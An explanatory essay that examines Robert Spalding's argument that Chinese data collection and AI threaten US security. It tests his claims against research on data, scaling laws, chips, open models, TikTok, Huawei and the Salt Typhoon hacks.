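# Robert Spalding's argument that Chinese dominance in AI and data threatens US security

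## Who is Robert Spalding, and what does he argue?

Robert Spalding is a retired US Air Force brigadier general who writes and lectures on the rivalry between the United States and China. He argues that data is the raw material of artificial intelligence, that the Chinese Communist Party gathers it worldwide through apps and telecoms equipment, and that this gives the Party power over other societies and the individuals in them. He worries more about the data than about the equipment that carries it. In a talk in Ottawa in February 2020, Spalding (2020) complained that everyone was looking at Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, and hardly anyone was looking at the data.

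He came to this view fairly late. He flew the B-2 stealth bomber, and the Air Force sent him to Shanghai as a student from 2002 to 2004. He enjoyed it so much that he planned to return to work there after he retired. He changed his mind around 2014, when he became China adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military adviser. In *Stealth War*, a talk at the Westminster Institute that shares its title with his first book, Spalding (2021) recalled that a fund manager who had pulled out of China sent him a briefing. It described a campaign against American companies of every size, aimed at whatever technology or market share the Party wanted. Spalding, who had spent his career learning how bombing produces political results, thought this campaign could produce them without bombing.

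He then served as defence attaché in Beijing and, in 2017, as senior director for strategy at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. His memo proposing a secure national 5G network leaked in January 2018, and he retired that November. He then published two books, *Stealth War* (2019) and *War Without Rules* (2022). He now runs SEMPRE, which sells hardened communications equipment, so he has a commercial interest in the danger he describes.

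### The "chief architect" of the 2017 strategy

Much of Spalding's authority rests on the claim that he was the "chief architect" of the December 2017 National Security Strategy. An administration uses this document to explain how it sees the world and what it plans to do about it, and the administration wrote in the 2017 version that two decades of engagement with rivals had mostly failed. That description of Spalding appears in a biography from SEMPRE, prepared for an April 2024 congressional hearing, and in IDGA's *Brigadier General Rob Spalding*, a speaker profile from a defence-conference organiser.

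People who followed the drafting credited others. *Trump's New National-Security Strategy Projects Confidence* (2017), a comment published on the day of release by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, names national security adviser H.R. McMaster, Dina Powell and Nadia Schadlow as the team that crafted the strategy. The Texas National Security Review congratulated McMaster and his staff, singling out Schadlow and Seth Center. Statecraft's *How the National Security Strategy Gets Made*, an interview with Schadlow, introduces her as lead architect and primary author. She describes setting the agenda for about a dozen significant meetings between departments and sometimes sending drafts as PDFs so that colleagues couldn't change her wording.

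Spalding probably had a narrower role, helping to supply the strategy's idea of competition with China while Schadlow led the writing. The Westminster Institute's speaker note credits him with the strategy's "framework for national competition", and in his talk there he said only that he had worked on "the architecture and framework". He held a senior strategy post on McMaster's staff and brought with him several years of Pentagon research on Chinese economic pressure. He seems to count that research as part of the document, which would explain why he said in Ottawa that work on the strategy began in the summer of 2014, two and a half years before the administration took office.

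He is similarly loose about what the strategy says on data. In Ottawa he said it identifies data as "the strategic resource" of the 21st century. The introduction to the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) makes a weaker claim: "Data, like energy, will shape U.S. economic prosperity and our future strategic position". It likens data to energy but doesn't rank it above other resources, and the next sentence is about America making good use of its own data. The White House comes closer to Spalding's thesis on the previous page, where it accuses China and Russia of wanting to "control information and data to repress their societies and expand their influence".

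Spalding has made his own argument in pieces, over some six years of talks, articles and testimony. Put in order, it has five steps.

### 1. The country with the most data leads in AI

Engineers build a modern AI system by showing it examples, called training data. The system adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, then applies what it has learned to new cases. Spalding argues first that more examples make a better system. "The more data you have, the better your AI is," he told British MPs in June 2020, in evidence printed in the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020). A year later, at the Westminster Institute, he concluded that the country with the most data will take the lead in technology.

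His evidence is more economic than technical. In Ottawa he compared the most valuable American companies of 2007, including AT&T, General Electric and ExxonMobil, with those of 2018, which he said were Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google. Netflix was never that large, but he is right about the overall shift. Between those years, four phone companies spent $250 billion on 4G networks. By his account they never earned it back, because the firms that held the users' data "took all the value out of the system". This is decent evidence that data made some companies rich, but it does little to show whether more data makes a better AI model.

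Mike Rogers, a former congressman who testified beside Spalding to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee in 2020, supported Spalding's premise with figures. He said Chinese developers could draw on 700 or 800 million people, with one or two thousand data points on each, and that algorithms improve with bigger databases. Rogers offered this to explain why Chinese algorithms performed as well as they did, but he insisted that America was ahead in many places, so one can accept Spalding's premise without sharing his pessimism.

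In most of his talks, Spalding makes this step by comparing data to oil. In Ottawa he credited Kai-Fu Lee, whom he introduced as China's leading thinker on AI, with saying that China is to data what Saudi Arabia is to oil. He credited Lee again before the MPs that June. By June 2021 he was instead saying that becoming "the Saudi Arabia of data" was the Party's goal, "in their own words".

Lee is a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in China, and his comparison was about how much data the country has. Spalding presented it as a statement of the Chinese government's intent, but cited no Party text for it. The closest he came was a story in the same talk, in which China's leaders told the American president that they could look into every corner of their own country and of his. Spalding did not say when this happened or how he knew.

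### 2. 5G moves collection from the phone into the city

5G is the fifth generation of mobile networks, the successor to the 4G that made smartphones so useful. Phone companies advertise its speed, but Spalding told the MPs that it was more important as a way of building "an industrial internet" for self-driving cars and automated factories.

Spalding had already explained the consequences for privacy in *The Huawei Threat*, an article published in The Hill around the time of the 2019 Hong Kong protests over extradition to the mainland. Under 4G, smartphones collected the data, and anyone who disliked that could leave their phone at home. A 5G network connects machines, and Spalding expected the number of connected devices to rise from 10,000 to 3 million per square mile, which is close to the industry's design target of a million per square kilometre. Many of those devices would be cameras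 and sensors able to recognise passers-by, and people on the street could not opt out.

In Ottawa he illustrated the idea with an example. You walk out of a building and say "Uber". A camera recognises your face and reads your lips, and a car arrives, probably without a driver. He said he had seen the beginnings of this in Beijing in 2017, where a customer could order lunch by phone, put the phone away, and have a server greet him by name because a camera had identified him at the door. He asked the Canadians who owns the data.

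This step of the argument has held up worst, since city infrastructure has not taken over the smartphone's functions. Spalding gave his account again in an August 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post as *Cyber Loopholes, Rare Earth Metals and Cognitive Warfare* (2025). He began with the iPhone of 2007 and mentioned 5G only in passing.

### 3. Chinese firms must serve the Party

Data held by a Chinese company matters to Spalding because he thinks the company cannot keep it from the state. He explained this most fully in the 2025 interview, where he said that Americans negotiating with a Chinese firm believe they are dealing with a business, but the firm is legally bound to act for the Party. In his view, they are therefore also dealing with the Chinese equivalents of the US intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Treasury. He said that laws oblige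 citizens to spy for the government, but did not name the laws.

In the article for The Hill, Spalding had made the same argument starting from data. Beijing treats data as critical national infrastructure and therefore as sovereign, which it takes to mean under state control. Spalding claimed that this sovereignty follows the data abroad, so that a company that moves files from its Beijing office to its Los Angeles office has, in his words, "just transferred sovereignty". In 2020 he added a financial link, telling the MPs that the big Chinese internet companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent pool money to subsidise network equipment overseas because they want access to the data it carries.

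In a 2025 interview, Spalding told Jan Jekielek of *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper fiercely hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, that his time in China had taught him not to look for a "smoking gun" because the Party keeps its secrets too well. He reaches his conclusions by comparing what the Party wants with what then happens. This is a sensible way to form suspicions about a closed government, but it provides only weak confirmation, since almost any outcome that suits Beijing can be read as Beijing's work.

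### 4. Whoever holds the data can reward, punish and persuade

Spalding wrote in The Hill that "whoever owns the data is king", and he called the social credit score "the means to rule". He described a system in which good citizens get better schools, jobs and health care, while protesters and people with the wrong friends lose them, and children inherit their parents' score. But China's actual social credit system has been a patchwork of blacklists, local pilot schemes and company records, with no single national score for each person.

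In the 2021 talk, Spalding described a more general mechanism, in which a government uses data to learn what people want and need, then uses its control over access to goods and services to reward them for behaving as it likes. He said China was increasingly doing this inside the United States, and gave two examples. Daryl Morey, the general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, nearly lost his job over a tweet about Hong Kong, and Marriott fired Roy Jones, an employee earning about $15 an hour, for liking a tweet about Tibet. Both are ugly cases of pressure on Americans, but neither required any collected data. The posts were public, and Beijing had leverage over the employers because they did business in China.

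Spalding's favourite example of persuasion is a march through New York to Trump Tower shortly after the 2016 election, which he says Russian operatives created with bots, social media and data analysis. He gave the crowd as 10,000 in the article and as 15,000 to 25,000 in Ottawa. The case supports the idea that a foreign state can use American platforms to get Americans to march, but it also suggests that the state can do so without owning the platform or the network underneath it.

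Spalding has the same worry about the United States. He said in 2021 that Washington was designed to keep any one party from gathering too much power, but that "Silicon Valley was built for authoritarianism", because a company that accumulates data also accumulates power over the people the data describes. He had told the Canadians that America's "own corporate system" had built the tools for undermining American society while the Pentagon was spending $800 billion on the military. In 2025 he went further and said that information had become centralised in much the same way in both countries, by the Party's design in China and through the merging of media and technology companies in America. When Jekielek objected that the two were not the same, Spalding agreed that America has no single ruling party but maintained that the effect was similar.

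This makes him more consistent than a plain China hawk, but it also complicates his case. If the danger is the accumulation of data itself, keeping Chinese companies out addresses only part of it.

### 5. This is warfare, and the US military is not organised to meet it

Political warfare means using information, money, trade and technology to change another country's politics without armed force. Spalding thinks the Party is waging it and that no part of the American armed forces is responsible for dealing with it. After the fund manager's briefing reached him, he took it to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and then to four-star generals across the services. They agreed that the threat was serious but considered it somebody else's responsibility, because "their challenge was bombs". He and his colleagues then asked the Commerce, Treasury and Justice departments and the FBI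 who was working on it, and by his account nobody was. Private companies held most of the evidence, and the law restricts what intelligence agencies may collect on Americans at home. One result was an Air Force office of commercial and economic analysis, which began studying the defence supply chain in 2015 and 2016.

He made the same complaint ten years later. In the Singju Post transcript, he says that the United States leaves information warfare to civil affairs units and the National Guard, and that nobody is responsible for answering campaigns aimed at Americans. The first claim is too strong, since the Army has long had active-duty psychological operations groups at Fort Bragg. But those groups work on foreign audiences, so the gap he describes at home is real. He holds up Taiwan as a country that does better. He met President Tsai Ing-wen there in 2020 and learned of non-governmental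 groups and software set up to spot and counter disinformation.

### *Unrestricted Warfare*

Spalding finds the theory behind China's strategy in *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two colonels of the People's Liberation Army, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui. The book describes how a weaker country might fight a stronger one by means other than battle, including finance, trade and computer networks. Spalding's *War Without Rules* is a commentary on it. He told The Jordan Harbinger Show that he wrote the commentary because people had accused him of wearing a tinfoil hat, and he wanted them to read the Chinese authors for themselves and compare the text with events.

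Spalding draws two lessons from the colonels. The first is that American forces destroyed Iraq's army so quickly in the 1991 Gulf War that no Chinese officer could want a conventional fight with them. The second is that China could work from inside America, because America was giving it access to its companies, universities and media, and the internet was widening that access. Americans would "just think of it as business". Spalding compares the colonels' book to Machiavelli more readily than to Sun Tzu because he thinks it is more about politics than war.

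Harbinger called the book a plan, as many people do, but Spalding answered that it was doctrine. Military doctrine draws principles from past wars to help officers think about the next one, and it contains no schedule or list of targets. The book therefore can't show that Beijing decided on any particular action. Spalding's answer fits poorly with the subtitle of his own book, *China's Playbook for Global Domination*. Even "doctrine" overstates the book's status, since two colonels wrote it under their own names and it was never an official manual. In 2025 Spalding also conceded that no one could apply the colonels' ideas to a whole population until the iPhone and 4G arrived.

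### From 5G to influence

Spalding's emphasis among the five steps has changed over time. From 2019 to 2021 he talked mostly about the first two and treated AI as the prize to be won with data. In his written testimony to the House Oversight Committee in April 2024, he did not devote a sentence to either 5G or artificial intelligence. He described the whole conflict as one of "influence", which he traced through universities, business, finance and local politics. He spent half a sentence on data collection, saying that the shopping app Temu harvests data, before turning to TikTok's effect on young people's opinions.

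Spalding discussed AI again in the 2025 interview, this time as a tool for changing minds. He said that phones and social media began collecting data about people and feeding it back to them in attractive forms, then TikTok began to shift their attitudes, and now AI was contributing too. He called the result "cognitive warfare". China would not need the world's best model or the most training data to use AI this way.

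When Jekielek asked what he would say to people who wanted evidence that the Party uses TikTok this way, Spalding cited a YouTuber who had lived in China for ten years and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how people pick up prejudices without noticing. The YouTuber offers one man's reading of Chinese messaging, which Spalding called more overt than what he had in mind, and Kahneman's work is about people in general. The later version of Spalding's argument therefore depends less on Chinese AI than the earlier one did, and more on a claim about persuasion that is very hard to measure.

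## Does having more data give China better AI?

More data helps China with some kinds of AI. There is good evidence that Chinese police data helped companies that make face-recognition software. The case is much weaker for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, where China is shorter of chips than of text. Spalding and many who agreed with him did not draw this distinction.

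One of them was William Schneider, a former US under secretary of state and a colleague of Spalding's at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Schneider (2019) stated the premise strongly in *China, 5G, and Dominance of the Global “Infosphere”*. He expected that 5G networks might carry data from 125 billion devices by 2030. He argued that whoever dominated the networks would collect that data, and that it would help China dominate the science of AI, because training requires extremely large data sets. "The more data, the more accurate will be the results," he wrote.

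Other things being equal, he was right, and for language models researchers can say roughly how right. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their errors:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and D is the amount of training text. E, A and B are constants. Doubling the text shrinks the last term by about 18% and doesn't change the other two. More data therefore always helps a little, but a developer who keeps adding text without also making the model bigger soon gains very little. Bigger models need more compute, the processing power of specialised chips.

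### Different systems learn from different data

The formula also holds only if the additional data is the right kind. A face-recognition system needs many pictures of the same people, taken from different angles and in different light, and labeled by person. A police force with street cameras and a file of identity photographs has this kind of data.

A recommendation system, like the one that picks the next TikTok video, needs a record of what people watched, skipped and bought. Users label this data for free every time they swipe. A language model needs text and computer code, most of which comes from the public web. Later in training, it also needs examples of good answers and problems whose solutions a program can check.

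These kinds of data can't replace one another. Even a billion hours of footage from a Chinese railway station would do very little to help a chatbot draft a contract, and records of everyone's purchases would be useless for matching faces. The sensors that worried Schneider and Spalding would mostly produce the first two kinds.

### Police cameras and face recognition

The best evidence for the premise comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), in which the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman asked whether Chinese companies make more software when the state gives them more data. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies producing face-recognition AI, nearly all that exist, and matched them to a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A company that works for the police often gets to use police data. One contract in Heilongjiang province called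 for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

Winning a police contract also brings money, prestige and government connections, any of which might help a company grow. The economists therefore compared police contractors only with each other. Of the 919 firms whose first government contract came from a public-security agency, 387 had signed with an agency in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) that had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median. The other 532 had signed with agencies in prefectures with fewer cameras per resident. The economists then counted the new software each firm registered with the government before and after its contract.

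Over three years, firms with camera-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with camera-poor ones, an increase of 20.2% over their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups had not been diverging before the contracts, and the result held when the economists controlled for each firm's size, age and funding. Yang told Harvard Magazine, in *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), that the likely reason was "algorithm spillover", in which a company can train an algorithm for the police and use it again in a product for shops.

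The effect is real but modest, as the standard error on the commercial figure implies a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Firms with camera-poor contracts also raised their commercial output, by about 5.8 products over the same three years, so plentiful data added about a third to the increase that followed police contracts in general. The economists also counted products rather than measuring how accurately they recognised faces, whereas Spalding and Schneider's claim was about accuracy.

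Later work by the same three economists and Andrew Kao found larger effects, but for something broader than data. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) looked at police contracts signed just after local unrest, when the authorities were presumably buying AI to keep order. Within two years, the firms that won these contracts had released about 10 more products than firms without one, an increase of 48.6%, and about five of the additional products were commercial. The firms were also three times as likely to start exporting.

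Protests might be more common in booming cities where software firms do well anyway, so the team repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather would predict, and got similar results. They also compared the police contractors with firms that had won contracts from other government agencies in the same areas of unrest, and the police contractors still did better. But this comparison measures the combined effect of everything that comes with a police contract, including the money and the demanding customer as well as the video.

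Beraja and colleagues, however, describe most of the new products as "micro-inventions" and say they do not think China's AI innovation is rooted primarily in repression. The two studies support Spalding's argument only insofar as they support the idea that a surveillance state can help its AI companies. The police filmed people in China, so the studies don't show whether data about Americans would help those companies more.

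One argument for collecting foreign data is that it adds variety. Gorman (2021), in *China's Data Ambitions*, pointed out that a more diverse data set expands what an AI system can do, and suggested that this might be one motive for Chinese collection in developing countries. Huawei was then advertising that its city-management and policing systems were in use in 160 cities across more than 100 countries and regions. The argument is most convincing for face recognition, because a system trained only on Chinese faces will make more mistakes elsewhere.

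### Why data is not like oil

Two analyses, from 2019 and 2020, explained that data, unlike oil, is worth more to some users than to others. Kai-Fu Lee's comparison of China to Saudi Arabia, which Spalding liked to repeat, overlooks this difference.

Matt Sheehan wrote *Much Ado About Data* (2019) for MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. He compares data to labour. A country may have a huge workforce, but its economy also depends on what the workers can do and whether they can move to where the jobs are. Sheehan split data into five dimensions and judged which country led on each.

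| Dimension | Who led in 2019 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Neither clearly | Chinese firms could grow quickly at home, but Facebook had 2.3 billion users worldwide and WeChat 1.1 billion |
| Depth (how much is known about each user) | China | Urban Chinese people ran more of their offline lives through their phones |
| Quality | United States | American records were more reliable, and more of them were digital and consistently organised |
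| Diversity | United States | American platforms had users of many more languages and ethnicities |
| Access to data from public spaces | China | City governments shared camera and traffic data with companies |

Sheehan called these judgements relatively subjective and gave few measurements. Still, the table casts doubt on the claim that China simply has more data. China's advantages were in data suited to surveillance and consumer apps, where Chinese companies were also strongest.

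In *Messier than Oil* (2020), a paper on military AI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) challenged the comparison of data to oil. CSET argued that adding up each country's raw data reveals little, because data has to suit a particular application and must be stored digitally, cleaned, labeled and prepared for training. The country that first completes this work for a given application has the advantage in that application, even if another country has more raw data.

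CSET also thought that commercial data would do little for weapons and other operational military systems. Footage from self-driving taxis in Shenzhen, for example, would not prepare an unmanned vehicle for a shelled road with no lane markings.

In 2019 Sheehan wrote that systems able to generate their own training data might make data less important, and chips and researchers more important. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Developers now train language models on mathematics and programming in a similar way, by having the model attempt problems and a program check its answers. Chips have certainly become more important. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010.

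CSET's distinction between commercial and military data is less clear now that one language model can do both kinds of work. Joseph Lin, who runs the American company Twenty Technologies, listed military uses for such models in *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin, 2026), his testimony to a congressional commission. They included coding for cyber operations, answering officers' questions and writing propaganda. Lin was warning about Chinese data collection, but a model can learn most of these skills from public text and code, which American and Chinese developers can both download.

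If anything, the public web favours English speakers. Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), an essay reposted on an American political site, puts Chinese at 5.2% of Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, and English at 43.2%. Chinese developers can also train on the English pages, so this is not a severe handicap, but China's population of 1.4 billion has not given them more public web text to train on.

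Beijing has meanwhile tried to improve the data it has by setting up a National Data Bureau to oversee the country's data and create a market in it. Yet *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, reports that even in this centralised state, agencies and companies still keep data in separate silos and local protectionism hinders sharing.

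### What could a developer do with two petabytes?

In Ottawa, Spalding said that GTCOM, a state-linked Chinese translation company, collects 2 to 3 petabytes of data a year. A petabyte is 10^15 bytes, enough to fill a thousand one-terabyte home computer drives. Spalding's figure allows a rough test of how much foreign data might matter to a language model.

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words that take up about 4 bytes each in English. If GTCOM collected 2 petabytes and all of it was text, it would have about 500 trillion tokens. Alibaba said it trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion.

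The DeepMind team's work in 2022 led to a rule of thumb that a developer gets the most from a fixed budget of compute by using about 20 tokens for each parameter. To use 500 trillion tokens in that proportion, a developer would need a model with 2.5 × 10^13 parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is:

6 × (2.5 × 10^13) × (5 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^28 operations

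Leading labs no longer publish the size of their training runs, so the easiest comparison is with one lab's total computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, used OpenAI's disclosures about electric power to estimate that the company has computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for real training. At that rate, all of OpenAI's chips, doing nothing else, would need about three and a half years to complete the training. With 3 petabytes of data they would need nearly eight, because the model grows along with the data and the computation required rises with the square of the amount of data.

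This calculation makes the data look harder to use than it is, because developers don't have to follow the 2022 rule. Many now train smaller models on far more text, since smaller models are cheaper to run. Training a trillion-parameter model on all 500 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^27 operations, or about seven weeks on OpenAI's chips. But by the end of that training, each additional token would improve the model very little.

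In another respect, the calculation overstates how much useful text the data contains. Gorman notes that GTCOM gathers material through speech and video recognition as well as translation. A petabyte of video contains far fewer words than a petabyte of text, and much of the text would be repetitive or badly written. The number of useful tokens might be a small fraction of 500 trillion, though nobody outside the company could say how small.

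A Chinese language-model developer that received the whole collection would probably run short of chips before it ran short of text. An intelligence agency looking up one person's messages would not have that problem, since searching an archive takes far less compute than training a model on it.

### China is short of chips, but its models are close behind

The shortage of chips is severe. American companies keep building larger AI data centres. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft and Meta sites have both held that record.

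Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, cannot make enough chips to keep pace, mainly because it is short of the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's supply of usable memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, partly because Nvidia's chips get more computing out of each gigabyte. American export controls are meant to preserve this gap.

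Chinese models are months behind the best closed models, whereas we would expect them to be years behind if compute decided everything. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best closed models reached the current scores of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

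Other measures give a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading open model in that analysis was again Chinese.

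All of these compare open models with closed ones. They are a decent guide to how China compares with the US only because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, and they leave out anything either side has not released. They also don't establish why China is behind. But Spalding predicted that the country with the most data would lead in AI, so either China does not have the most useful data or his prediction is wrong for language models.

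### Learning from American models

Chinese developers may have kept so close partly through a kind of data that Spalding did not discuss. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model to reproduce its answers. These answers are much better training material than ordinary web pages because they are clean and on topic, and often set out the steps of the reasoning. The second model therefore needs less text and less compute to reach a similar standard.

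War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, argued in 2026 that distillation was a major reason the gap between American and Chinese models was narrowing. It cited Stanford's AI Index, in which the American lead on the Arena leaderboard had shrunk from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. The timing fits, but better training methods in China could have produced the same figures, so they don't measure how much of the improvement came from distillation.

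Outsiders also have trouble telling deliberate distillation from accidental distillation. In material published with a 2025 paper in *Nature*, the Chinese lab DeepSeek denied deliberately training its base model on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its own model might have learned from them indirectly. Any developer who trains on recent web pages will take in some of these answers.

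Distillation, which trains a model on a better model's outputs, partly supports the idea that data is valuable, since the right data can make up for a lack of chips. But it doesn't support the idea that a country grows strong by recording people at home and abroad, because the data comes from the better model. Relying on that model also makes distillation poorly suited to overtaking it.

### Users, factories and robots

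American labs may also have a data advantage. Nathan Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed labs could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. A lab that serves its own model sees which answers people accept or reject, while a lab that gives its model away for others to run sees much less of this feedback. Spalding's reasoning about data and market share could therefore apply to language models, but with American companies in the position he assigned to China.

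China's best chance of a data advantage is probably in data from physical work. Lin told the commission that China deploys cheap models in factories, warehouses and robots as a way to produce data, which then improves the next models. He was drawing on a March 2026 paper written for the commission, which argued that nobody can get such data by copying the web or generating it artificially. An advantage here is plausible, because there is no web-sized archive of robot arms picking up awkward objects, and China has an enormous number of factories. But nobody has yet tested it the way Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested the effect of police cameras.

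Spalding's premise therefore holds for face recognition and very likely for recommendation, may come to hold for industrial robots, and is a poor guide to language models. Of the first three, recommendation depends most on data from foreigners, because an app has to learn its users' tastes. The most useful data for face recognition and robots comes largely from Chinese streets and factories, so the United States could not cut it off by banning an app or a brand of telecoms equipment.

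## What can Beijing collect through apps, telecom equipment and cloud services, and what can it do with the data?

Data about Americans could be useful to Beijing even if it does little for Chinese AI. An intelligence agency, for example, may only want to know whom an official called last night. China has collected this sort of data on an enormous scale, but the best-documented cases are hacks of American systems. Spalding worries more about Chinese companies gathering data in the course of ordinary business and the state then taking it. Chinese law allows this, but there is much less evidence that Beijing has done it.

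### What Chinese law requires

Spalding says that Chinese citizens must spy for their government, probably referring to the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts" and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn.

In *TikTok and US national security*, Georgia Tech researchers Mueller and Farhat argue that American officials have quoted Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law out of context. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and lawful interests, Article 19 forbids agencies to exceed their authority, and Article 27 lets people complain about abuses. They conclude that Article 7 does not permit unlimited collection.

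They are right about the text, but they concede that China has no independent judiciary, so a company that refused a request could not count on a court to protect it. Spalding exaggerates when he says, in the 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that every citizen is "in the Chinese version of the CIA by law", but he is right that a Chinese company can't reliably refuse a request.

But Beijing can use the law only against people it can reach, so for any app or service, it matters a great deal whether somebody in China can open its files.

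### TikTok and Temu

In his 2024 testimony, Spalding described Temu as a tool for harvesting data and TikTok as a tool for shaping opinion. TikTok also collects a lot of data. Mueller and Farhat list the phone's make and identifying numbers, the user's email address or phone number, and the user's uploaded videos, comments and followers. The app also collects location data if the user allows it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the software and judged its data collection to be within industry norms.

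Mueller and Farhat also doubt that Beijing controls the company. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is a Cayman Islands company, and when they wrote, three of its five directors represented Western investors. In 2021, state entities bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave them a seat on that subsidiary's board but not on the parent's or TikTok's. Mueller and Farhat describe a company trying to keep its Chinese and foreign businesses apart so that it can sell abroad.

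In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that the separation had failed in at least one case. Employees trying to find out who was leaking to the press had looked up the TikTok data of two journalists, from *Forbes* and the *Financial Times*. The employees compared the journalists' IP addresses, which give a rough location, with those of staff they suspected. ByteDance dismissed four people, two of them in China.

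This is the most important documented case of misuse at TikTok. The motive was corporate, and there is no public sign that the government asked for the search or saw the results. But it was the kind of search an intelligence agency would want, and employees subject to Chinese law took part in it.

The case also weakens Mueller and Farhat's main argument, that China doesn't need TikTok's cooperation to spy on its users. They point out that anyone can read public posts and that free tools can find the same username across many social networks. By their account, TikTok data is useful for espionage only if the user has a sensitive job and uses the app in a revealing way. Their argument holds for posts, comments and lists of followers, but not for the IP address of someone who never posts, which is what ByteDance's employees were after.

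They are more convincing when they compare TikTok with what Chinese hackers already have. Investigators have blamed China for stealing security-clearance files and other personnel records covering 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human-resources agency. They have also blamed it for stealing 500 million guest records from Marriott, some with passport numbers, and the credit records of 143 million people from Equifax. For most purposes, any of these would be more useful to a spy than a record of the videos someone liked on TikTok.

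There is less evidence about Temu. Any shopping app has to collect names, addresses and purchases, so Spalding's statement that Temu harvests data is true but could describe any large retailer. The best reason for suspicion is that in March 2023 Google suspended Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping app from the same parent company, after finding malware in versions distributed outside Google's store. Arkansas sued Temu the following year, alleging that its app could access far more of a user's phone than a shopping app needs. None of this shows that Temu gave Americans' data to the Chinese state.

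### Could Huawei read the traffic?

A mobile network carries calls, messages and web traffic. It also produces metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and from roughly where. The phone company owns the equipment, but the supplier writes the software, sends regular updates and may log in remotely to fix faults. A supplier could hide code in an update to copy some of this data and send it elsewhere. Encryption would protect the content of many messages, but usually not the metadata.

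In June 2020, the Labour MP Kevan Jones asked Mike Rogers, who was giving evidence to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee, how Huawei could switch off a network that it didn't control. Rogers answered that whoever installs the updates can disrupt the machines that receive them, perhaps by taking down part of the network or slowing it until it is overwhelmed.

Jones then raised the harder objection that hackers don't need Chinese hardware to get into a system, and that an operator would notice data leaving its network and stop it. He thought hacking was the bigger threat.

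Spalding didn't really answer, and talked instead about the open design of the internet, the finances of phone companies and Beijing's interest in data. He then said that 5G's software and equipment had 3,000 vulnerabilities, and that operators were adding 5G radios to networks that were already insecure. If so, Jones had a point, because hackers can exploit those weaknesses whoever made the equipment.

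The committee's report that October took a position between the two. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that it always assumed Beijing might compel Huawei to build secret access into its products, but that it had seen no specific evidence of this in Britain. British specialists had been able to inspect Huawei's source code for years and had found poor engineering, which the head of the NCSC said was not direct evidence of deliberate sabotage.

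The MPs concluded that Huawei had been a significant but manageable risk until May 2020, when American sanctions cut it off from reliable chips and made its future products harder to check. They also found "clear evidence of collusion" between Huawei and the Party's apparatus. They based this partly on Huawei's ownership and the subsidies it had received, so the phrase doesn't mean that anyone had caught Huawei stealing data.

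UTS (2022), a summary of research from the University of Technology Sydney, called the espionage claims against Huawei "vague and poorly substantiated". It said that banning Huawei might be prudent but would distract from a larger problem. Western governments, it said, had deliberately prevented full encryption of network data so that their own police could read it.

### Salt Typhoon

Jones's objection has since had a fairly good test. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The hackers stole call records in bulk, listened to some calls and read some messages, mostly those of people in government and politics. They also copied information about wiretaps ordered by US courts, which is close to what the Sydney researchers had warned about.

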